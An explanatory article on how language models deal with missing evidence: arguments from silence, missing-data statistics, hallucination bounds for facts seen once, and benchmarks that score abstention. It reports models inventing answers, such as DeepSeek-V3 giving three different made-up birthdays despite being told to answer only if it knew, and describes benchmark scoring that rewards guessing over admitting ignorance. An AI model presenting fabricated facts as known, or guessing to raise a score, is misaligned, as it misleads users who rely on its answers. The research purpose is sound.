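# How language models handle gaps and absences in their evidence

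## What a gap in the evidence is, and what a model can learn from one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them about history, medicine, law and their own documents, and often the material needed to settle the question is missing. Sometimes the model answers anyway, as fluently as when the evidence is plentiful. Researchers usually call plausible but false output "hallucination", a broader category than answers given where evidence is missing, because it also includes arithmetic errors and garbled versions of well-documented facts.

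A gap is a place where evidence needed for an answer is missing. It can be in the world's written record, the model's training data or the input. If a family wants to know what a great-great-grandmother did for a living and nobody ever wrote it down, the gap is in the written record, and no search will close it. The Society of American Archivists calls this "archival silence". If a parish newsletter printed the opening date of a village hall and the only copy sits in a drawer, the date is in the written record but not in the training data. If someone pastes a rental contract into a chatbot with page four missing and asks how much notice the tenant has to give, the gap is in the input, and the landlord's copy would fill it.

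These call for different replies. "Nobody knows" suits the great-great-grandmother, "I don't know, but a local source might" suits the village hall, and "page four is missing" suits the contract. A model without a search tool has no direct way to tell whether a fact was never recorded or is recorded somewhere it can't look. With the contract, the model could easily answer with a typical notice period, because its training data probably included thousands of rental contracts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a related error. When asked whether a conclusion follows from a given premise, models may rely on whether the conclusion appeared in their training data.

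Interpolation is building an answer from patterns in similar cases, and it isn't wrong in itself. A historian who writes "most towns of this size had a printing press by 1850, so this one probably did" is interpolating, and the reader can see the reasoning. Interpolation becomes gap-filling when the writer gives a specific answer and leaves out the "probably" and the reason for it.

### When silence is evidence

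Missing evidence can be informative. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false under fairly ordinary conditions. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is some evidence that no bear came by. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes concludes that a dog knew the culprit because it did not bark.

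Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of an observation, gives the size of the effect. Write H for the hypothesis that a town once had a printing press, and "silence" for the observation that a search of the records found no mention of one. Then:

P(H | silence) = P(silence | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(silence | H) × P(H) + P(silence | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose the probability that a town had a press is 0.3 before anyone looks for records, and that a town without a press never leaves a record of one, so P(silence | not H) is 1. If a press would have left a surviving record with probability 0.9, the probability of silence despite a press is 0.1. The numerator is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, the denominator is 0.03 + 0.7 = 0.73, and the probability of a press falls to about 0.04. If the probability of a surviving record is only 0.1, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the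 denominator is 0.27 + 0.7 = 0.97, and the probability of a press falls only to about 0.28.

So a missing record nearly rules out a press in one case and barely changes the odds of one in the other, because a press would have been much more likely to leave a record in the first case. Someone who has no idea how likely a record would have been can't tell how much its absence matters. Similarly, failing to find a fossil intermediate between two species is only very slight evidence against their common ancestry, because fossils form so rarely.

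Stephens's general condition is that the evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given everything else one knows. Background knowledge can make this condition fail. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is no evidence about whether a bear came. The condition also fails when no one looks, because a person who never checks the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Even when the condition holds, it determines only the direction in which the probability should move, and the hypothesis may still be likely on other grounds.

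The philosopher Timothy McGrew divides the chance that an event would have left a record into three probabilities, an approach that Milstead applies to a Victorian dispute about the Gospels in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. They are the probability that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived so that historians today know of it. Multiplying the three gives an approximate chance of a record. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, and silence raises the probability that the event did *not* happen from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, the product is about 0.3, and silence raises that probability only to about 0.59, so the argument is weak even though each step is more likely than not.

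The Victorian dispute had more steps than that. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. Papias's own writings are lost. Eusebius's silence supports this conclusion only to the extent that, if Papias had known the Gospels, he would have noticed their standing and recorded it, his text would have survived long enough to reach Eusebius, and Eusebius would have noticed and recorded the reference in a text that also survived. Milstead generously puts the probability of noticing at 0.8 to 0.95 for each man, given their offices and what they had to read, but there are six probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.95, the silence raises an even chance that Papias did not know the Gospels to about 0.79. If each is 0.6, it raises that chance only to about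 0.51.

A fact has to pass through more steps to reach a language model than to reach a modern historian. After a record survives, somebody has to digitise it, the developer has to include it in the training data, and the model has to learn the fact well enough to reproduce it. If these three steps and McGrew's three each have a probability of 0.9, silence raises an even chance that an event didn't happen only to about 0.68. Those numbers are illustrative, and for an obscure town the probabilities of the later steps may be far lower. For an event that would have been famous, they are close to 1, so a model's failure to produce any trace of it is excellent evidence that it didn't happen. To interpret silence properly, a model would need to estimate how well documented the subject is, which is different from knowing facts about it.

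### Why the evidence is missing

Statisticians focus more on why data are missing than on how much is missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gap. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the resulting three categories using the example of a weighing scale.

Data are *missing completely at random* if every case has the same chance of being missing. For example, if some weights go unrecorded because a scale's batteries happen to run out, the analyst loses information, but the remaining weights are still a fair sample.

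Data are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance of being missing differs between groups but is the same within each group, and the analyst can identify the groups. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If somebody recorded the surface each time, and failures happen by chance on each surface, the analyst can correct for the difference.

All other missing data are *missing not at random*. The chance of being missing varies for reasons the analyst does not know, which may include the missing value itself, as when a scale fails more often under heavy objects. The recorded weights are then too low on average, and the analyst cannot tell from them by how much. The analyst can find out more about why the data are missing, or test how much the conclusions change under different assumptions.

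All three kinds of gap can occur in the records of printing presses. A flood that hits archives by chance leaves gaps completely at random. If small towns kept poorer archives, and historians know the size of every town, the gaps may be random within each size group. But if officials burned the papers of towns whose presses had printed forbidden pamphlets, the records are missing partly because those towns had presses. Rubin showed that a likelihood-based or Bayesian analysis can properly leave out the process that caused the gaps when the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are distinct from those under study. The burned papers are not missing at random, so a historian or a model that treated those towns like their documented neighbours would get the wrong answer.

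Survivorship bias is the error of treating the recorded and preserved cases as if they were all the cases. The usual illustration is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on American warplanes in the Second World War. In the popular version, officers wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most holes, and Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit in the engine had not come back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman looked for the story's sources and found very little evidence for its best parts. A later note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis does confirm that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald worked out how to correct for the missing planes. Much of the rest is what Casselman calls "plausible reconstruction", which people used to fill gaps in the historical record.

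The surviving mathematics is more useful than the legend. In a worked example that Casselman takes from a survey of Wald's memoranda, 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Nobody can inspect the 20 lost planes. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought all of them down. As a first approximation, suppose also that a plane has the same chance q of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken. Then q has to satisfy:

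0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

Each numerator is the share of the 400 planes that returned with a given number of hits, and the 0.20 on the right is the share that either returned with hits or were lost. The solution is about 0.85, so each hit brings down roughly 15% of the planes that take it. This implies that about 12 of the 20 lost planes fell to their first hit.

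This recovers a surprising amount about planes that nobody saw again. But it depends on the assumptions and on knowing that 400 planes had set out, which the returning planes alone could not show. The statistician with the faulty scale has a similar advantage, since an empty cell in a table shows that a weight ought to be there. Ordinary text mostly lacks both marked gaps and a total count. The training data has no blank page for the town whose press went unrecorded, and no list of all the towns that should have had an entry. Gazetteers and library catalogues that list lost works come close to such a list, but they cover only a small part of what might be missing.

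### What next-token training does with a gap

Most of what a model learns comes from its first and longest stage of training, which consists of predicting text. The procedure is simple to describe:

1. A program cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.
2. The model takes in a stretch of text, such as "The town's first press opened in", and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one.
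3. The training program looks up the token that really does come next. Suppose it is "1842". The loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "1842". If that was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that "1842" would have had a slightly higher probability.
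5. It repeats this across the whole training set, which for large models runs to trillions of tokens.

Every term in the training loss requires an actual next token. A town that no text describes therefore adds nothing to the loss and causes no adjustment to the model. Training does lower the probability of tokens that didn't appear at a given point, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The model thus learns something about which tokens are absent from existing sentences, but this gives it no direct information about sentences that were never written.

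When a user asks about the undocumented town, the model's output comes from parameters shaped by data about other towns. If similar towns got their first presses at various dates over forty years, with no year more common than another, a well-trained model might give each year a probability of 2.5%, which describes the lack of evidence well. But to answer, the model has to emit one year. That choice discards the uncertainty in the probabilities, so the user sees a sentence that reads exactly like one about a well-documented town, even though it has a 39 in 40 chance of being wrong.

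The habits of writers probably make this worse. Someone who writes "the town's first press opened in" nearly always has a year to put next, because a writer who doesn't know the year tends to write a different sentence, or nothing. So admissions of ignorance are rarer in text than ignorance is among people, and they are missing not at random. A model that faithfully reproduces the statistics of its training data will reproduce that scarcity too.

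Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved part of this intuition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They showed that a model whose probabilities satisfy a suitable calibration condition must hallucinate at a certain rate on arbitrary facts, the kind that tend to appear only once in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as classification errors. If nothing available to the model separates true statements from false ones, statistical pressure in training will lead it to generate some false ones. They add that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, continue to encourage hallucination through their scoring. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 2.5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so they want to change how existing benchmarks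 score uncertainty.

A model can still learn about gaps, because some texts describe them outright. Historians write "no record survives" and "the date is unknown", encyclopedias report that scholars disagree, and Eusebius lists and quotes many works that have since disappeared. The ordinary prediction loss applies to these sentences too, so a model can learn which kinds of subject they tend to be about. With enough examples, it might learn something like the estimate that Bayes' rule requires of how likely a record is, such as that medieval peasants rarely left letters while modern heads of state leave many. But people can only write about gaps they have noticed, so the model would have to generalise from those to the gaps nobody noticed.

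Models can also learn about gaps after the prediction stage, when developers train them further on examples of good answers and reward preferred behaviour. Kalai and Vempala conclude that models which predict text well enough may need this stage to reduce hallucination on arbitrary facts. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, researchers have recently proposed rewards that explicitly penalise hallucination. The paper's survey reports that training with human feedback has improved truthfulness on several tests, but that the learned scoring systems used in place of human judges measure truthfulness imperfectly and can reward answers that merely sound right. Extra training on facts new to the model may also increase hallucination about facts it had learned before. Rewarding "I don't know" might teach a model to recognise missing evidence, or it might only teach the model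 to use the phrase when a question looks a certain way.

### The competing hypotheses and how to measure them

One hypothesis is that models represent gaps, meaning that their internal state differs when evidence is missing and the difference shapes their answers. The rival hypothesis is that models interpolate across gaps, treating an undocumented town as another point among the documented ones and giving whatever answer its neighbours suggest. Models might also represent gaps without acting on them, giving a specific year despite an internal signal that evidence is missing.

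Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from the model's answers alone. The model might invent a year because it has no signal at all, or because its training never connected a good signal to the words "I don't know". It might also answer "I don't know" correctly, but only because the town's name is unusual. Researchers therefore need to measure both what the model does and what information it carries.

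Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the evidence does not support one. "There was probably no press, since a press in that city would have left records" is an inference from silence rather than a full abstention, and it is the better answer where records were likely. Over-abstention means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never fill a gap but would be useless, so any test of abstention has to include answerable questions to catch over-abstention.

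Two rates describe the opposite failure, and many papers call both the "hallucination rate". The *fabrication rate* is the share of questions about an absent thing that receive a substantive answer. If a researcher asks about 50 invented towns and the model supplies a history for 20 of them, the rate is 40%. The *guess rate* applies to questions that do have answers, and is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions. If the model answers 50 questions about real towns with 40 right answers, 7 wrong answers and 3 abstentions, its guess rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%, even though it was wrong on only 14% of the questions.

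AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the common measure of the information a model carries. It applies to any score meant to separate two groups, such as a number computed from the model's internal state that should be higher when evidence is missing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three questions with a gap score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without a gap score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six ways to pair a question with a gap with one without. The question with the gap scores higher in four of those pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A score unrelated to gaps would have an AUROC of around 0.5, and a perfect score would have an AUROC of 1.

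AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the threshold for abstaining doesn't affect it, nor does whether the model abstains at all. A model could have an AUROC of 0.95 and a fabrication rate of 90% on the same questions, which would be strong evidence of a signal that the model fails to act on. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the model may merely interpolate or the researcher may have computed the score from the wrong part of the model.

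## Facts that appear only once in the training data

Kalai and colleagues open their paper with a test they ran in May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to give the date only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

A model that had learned a wrong date from a bad web page would probably have repeated it. Three different dates look more like random draws from a range of possible dates, as with the year of the undocumented town's first press. The prompt also allowed the model not to answer, but it gave a date anyway.

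The researchers also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but the wrong year. DeepSeek gave a different title and said the dissertation was from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third title and said MIT in 2007. All three titles suit a researcher in Kalai's field, so the models had something to interpolate from.

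Memorising every other computer scientist's birthday would not help someone guess Kalai's. Leaving out 29 February, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and a person's name, job or home town doesn't indicate which is right. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. They contrast them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning the rule, even if it has never seen that pair of numbers. Many facts fall in between. What a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday is close to arbitrary, unless the stranger eats the same lunch every day.

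### Estimating how much is missing

The Good-Turing method uses the repetitions in training data to estimate how much information, such as people's birthdays, is missing from it. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once.

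Suppose a training set contains 20 statements of people's birthdays. Eight are about Einstein, five are about a singer, three are about a footballer, and the other four are each about a different person who appears nowhere else. Those four make up 20% of the statements, so we estimate that a 21st statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new.

To see why this works, we can remove one of the 20 statements at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It is about someone missing from the other 19 only if it is one of the four one-offs, which has a chance of 4/20. The same reasoning applies to words in a book or species caught in a net.

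Twenty statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million independent statements, the estimate would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Four of the seven people in the example (57%) appear only once, but people whose birthdays rarely come up count for little in the estimate.

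Good-Turing estimation also covers only facts that the same source might eventually state. It can measure gaps in the training data but not gaps in the written record. The great-great-grandmother's occupation, for example, was never recorded, so it has no chance of appearing in the next document and the estimate doesn't account for it.

### From missing facts to wrong answers

Kalai and Vempala connected this estimate to hallucination. They considered a model that generates text with no prompt. They assumed that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contains no falsehoods, that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under those conditions, a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus a measure of miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.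 If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

The 2025 paper added prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and that the training data is free of errors. With probability of at least 99%, any base model, meaning one that has been through only the prediction stage of training, then satisfies:

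error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ is miscalibration. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With that much data, the paper's summary that a 20% share of questions answered only once implies at least 20% hallucination is a fair approximation. With only a million examples, the 1.5% term grows to nearly 12% and the minimum error rate drops to about 8%.

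Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often things happen. A forecaster is calibrated at the 30% level if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the annual average every day also meets it. In the formula, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers with individual probabilities above 1/E and the share of the time those answers occur in the text.

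Prediction training tends to make δ small. If the model gave those answers too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss, so a model that has finished training should gain little from doing so. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so, which fits this account.

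The proof turns the problem of generating true statements into the apparently easier problem of recognising them:

1. Make a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the source of the training data and half are wrong answers picked at random.
2. Let the model take the quiz by marking an item as true whenever it gives that answer a probability above 1/E.
3. Consider the people whose birthdays never appeared in training. The model's probabilities cannot depend on their real birthdays, so one can just as well imagine drawing those dates by lottery after training has ended. On these items the model does no better than a coin toss.
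4. Convert the quiz mistakes into false statements. If the model marks a wrong date as true, it gives that date enough probability to produce it sometimes. If it marks a right date as false, it has given that date very little probability, and a calibrated model must then spread the missing probability over other unlikely answers, nearly all of them wrong.

The error rate in generation is at least about twice the error rate on the quiz. If unseen birthdays make up 20% of the total, the model gets half of those items wrong, which adds 10 percentage points to its quiz error rate. Doubling that gives a generation error rate of at least about 20%.

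The unavoidable errors fall on facts that the model has never seen, and the facts seen once serve only to estimate how common those errors are. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes very close to the bound. It correctly recalls every birthday in the training data, including those that appear only once. For anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. Real models do worse, because one appearance is often not enough for them to learn a fact.

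The theory gives no statistical reason for models to invent references to academic papers, because papers usually appear in several places, such as CVs, library indexes and other papers' reference lists. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested three leading models on the authorship of 9,108 papers across eight disciplines and 13 citation levels, and found that the models invented authors more often for papers with fewer citations. But when the models could choose from a list, the results suggested that they mostly had the knowledge and had failed to retrieve it. This points to a related cause of error, but it is a different problem from a gap in the training data, and the singleton bound doesn't describe it.

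### Tests with controlled training data

Nobody can easily count how often each fact appears in the training data of a commercial model. The same birthday can be worded in many ways, and developers remove duplicate documents, which breaks the assumption of independent observations. Researchers have therefore tested the theory on data they control.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Their facts were film records with six parts: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They repeated some records many times and others rarely, drew 10,000 training examples from these, and had each model generate 10,000 new records. A record counted as a hallucination if it didn't match a real one, for instance if it gave a film the wrong director. As the share of facts seen only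 once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

The slope is half of what the share of one-offs alone would suggest. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. A count of one-offs therefore doesn't directly give a hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship depended on the type of model, its capacity and the data, and they treat the formula as a qualitative guide.

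They then deliberately increased miscalibration while keeping the share of one-offs fixed. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, halved hallucination in some cases. They also fine-tuned four small transformer models, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. With T5-Small and a 27.65% share of one-offs, they trained normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which reduced hallucination by roughly 40%.

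In two versions of GPT-2, however, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, the same late repetition made hallucination worse. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%, and repetition at both stages made little or no difference. All four models are old and tiny by current standards, and the researchers fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch. The journal version, published in February 2026, lists two reviewers whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala, so this isn't an entirely independent check.

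The 40% figure comes from biographies that the model generated freely, so the hallucination rate could fall simply because the model produced the repeated biographies more often. Miao and Kearns offer a similar explanation, that repetition concentrates probability on familiar facts and makes the model less likely to generate uncertain ones. They also measured errors when a prompt asked for a particular person's details. Accuracy on those prompts barely changed after the intervention, while ordinary training kept slowly improving it. A user who asks for one person's birthday has already picked the subject, so the model can't switch to someone whose details it learned better. I doubt this technique would have helped with Kalai's birthday.

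The birthday case is also harder than many others, because unseen birthdays follow no pattern. *Innovation* (2026) keeps the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and proves that any model that generates unseen statements must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however large its training set. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop that assumption for a limited set of promising candidates. If each candidate is true with probability γ, a model that proposes many of them averages γ/(1 − γ) true statements for each false one. At γ = 1/2, that is one discovery per hallucination. For a birthday, γ is 1/365, so the model averages one correct date for every 364 wrong ones.

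Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a target in a test set newer than the model's knowledge. Across two families of open-weight models, training sets with more one-off facts led to more discoveries. So one-off facts indicate how much lies beyond the training data, but whether a model can make useful guesses about it depends on whether the subject has a pattern to find.

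### Why abstaining is a way out

Kalai and Vempala write in the introduction to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that their result does not make the problem unsolvable, although the title suggests it does. The later paper says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, it describes a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

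The formula allows for abstention. For example, a model might correctly answer every birthday question covered by its training data and abstain on the other 20%. It then outputs "I don't know" 20 percentage points more often than the training text does, so δ is 20% and the lower bound on its error rate falls to zero. Calibration in this technical sense includes matching how rarely the writers of the training text admit ignorance, so the model is badly calibrated, though most users would call it more trustworthy.

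Other arguments that hallucination is inevitable have a different basis. *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, makes one such argument, and Kalai and colleagues agree that no model can reliably solve problems that are too hard to compute, such as breaking strong encryption. But "I don't know" is a valid answer to those problems too.

A program with a database can look up whether it has an answer, but a language model has to judge from whatever its parameters have retained. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) points out that random facts have no reusable structure, so a model can only tell them apart from falsehoods by memorising them. It proves that if a model stores only a limited amount of information per fact and still recalls a reasonable share of the facts, its rate of accepting falsehoods can't shrink to zero, even as plausible falsehoods vastly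 outnumber facts.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reaches a similar result and illustrates it with a network of 15,145 parameters. When training put more weight on recognising facts, the network became more confident about them, but also about a larger share of the non-facts. A model with limited memory can therefore still avoid hallucinating, but it may have to abstain on some facts it could have recalled. The theory does not establish how well a model's internal signals distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't.

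### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after further training, even though they could abstain, because benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the other 40. The second guesses on all 40 and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. On a benchmark that counts correct answers, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60. The leaderboard doesn't show that the second model guessed on every question it didn't know, while the first guessed on none.

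The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each answer from 1 to 10, but an abstention might still score lower than a passable answer containing hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would change little if a model that does well on them loses ground on all the others. It recommends that the established benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

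The penalty follows from a short calculation. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the result is positive when p is above t, zero when p equals t, and negative when p is below t. Abstaining scores zero, so it is better than answering exactly when the model's chance of being right is below the threshold.

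| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score with a 60% chance of being right | Expected score for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −8.97 |

The top row shows ordinary grading, where even guessing a random birthday is worthwhile. At a threshold of 0.5, the model that guessed on 40 questions scores 64 − 36 = 28, while the one that abstained still scores 60. The paper mistakenly gives 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 0.75; that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

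Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams, including India's JEE for engineering admissions, use or have used, and that hallucination researchers have studied. The newer part of the proposal is to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers, and testers can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds. Without a stated threshold, a model that often abstains may score higher under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains may score higher under another, so people can argue about which penalty is fair.

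The rule rewards accurate confidence estimates but doesn't give a model a way to produce them. A model that assigns 95% confidence to a wrong birthday will still answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose 9 points. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

It is also uncertain whether better benchmarks would change how developers train models. In a plain-language account of the paper, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark score doesn't adjust a model's parameters, but developers choose training methods that raise the scores they publish. If training still gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same reward, guessing will still earn more on average than abstaining, even if the benchmarks change.

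The argument from Kalai and colleagues is entirely theoretical, as Vempala said in a talk about it, so it includes no experiment in which new scoring rules made a model guess less. The birthday test gives some reason for caution about relying on instructions alone, because DeepSeek-V3 gave a date all three times even though it was plainly asked to answer only if it knew.

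## Obscure facts and poorly documented places

A birthday that never appears in the training data is an extreme case. Most obscure facts appear somewhere, such as a district's population in a government table or the founder of a provincial newspaper in two or three local histories, so a model has had a small chance to learn them. Researchers call these long-tail facts because a graph of facts ranked by how often they come up has a few very tall bars on the left and a long, low tail on the right.

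Models will be less accurate on long-tail facts, so it matters more whether their confidence falls too. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions about famous towns right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 5. Its guess rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered anyway, is 50%. On 100 questions about obscure towns, it gets only 30 right. If it still attempts 95 of them, it gives 65 wrong answers and its guess rate rises to 93%. If it attempts only 35, it gives 5 wrong answers and its guess rate falls to 7%. Its accuracy is 30% either way, so accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that abstains when it lacks the answer from one that guesses.

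### Accuracy falls as facts become rarer

Early research mostly measured accuracy. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) searched the training data of several open models for documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. To test whether the documents were the cause, the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of them, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts.

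In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured how popular each subject was by its Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. Retrieval (searching for relevant text and adding it to the model's input) helped most with unpopular subjects, where a small model with retrieval could beat a much larger one without it. On popular subjects, a misleading retrieved passage sometimes led a model to a wrong answer when it could have answered correctly from memory.

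Models have learned a lot since then, and many chatbots now search the web, but the effect of rarity remains. The leading models in *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) invented authors more often for less-cited papers, so any extra caution they showed with obscure papers didn't make up for the extra difficulty.

### Counting guesses separately from knowledge

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that measures knowledge and guessing separately. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the original 6,000 questions. An automated agent drafted them from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular source. For example, it narrowed a vague question about a contract law case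 to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also tried the questions on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough.

The answer to one question is the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A second model grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. A reply that the first model isn't certain without checking a reliable table counts as an abstention.

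The models have no search tool or documents to consult. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. All the answers come from published sources, so any gap is in what the model learned, not in the written record. The benchmark doesn't sort questions by how often the answer occurs in training data, so it shows how models behave on specialist facts in general but not how their behaviour differs between rare and very rare facts.

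The main score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and ignores abstentions and partly correct answers:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a penalty of one point corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. A model that abstained on everything would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper, because only three scored above zero.

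In calculating the guess rate, Artificial Analysis adds partly correct answers to the denominator. To get the share of *all* questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply its guess rate by the share it failed to get right:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

In 2025, GPT-5 at its high effort setting, which makes the model reason for longer before answering, shared the top accuracy of 39% and had a guess rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of the questions wrong (0.61 × 0.81). By April 2026, GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 57%, with a guess rate of 86% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It still got about 37% of the questions wrong, even though it could have abstained.

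The share of wrong answers fell by about 12 percentage points between those two OpenAI models, but only because the newer one answered more questions correctly. When it couldn't get a question right, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to guess. Other developers' models guessed much less in the same April comparison, at rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

### Guess rates in late 2026

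Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm cut the test to 3,000 questions, dropped those that had become too easy, removed 600 that it had already published, added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on this version because the questions are harder, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

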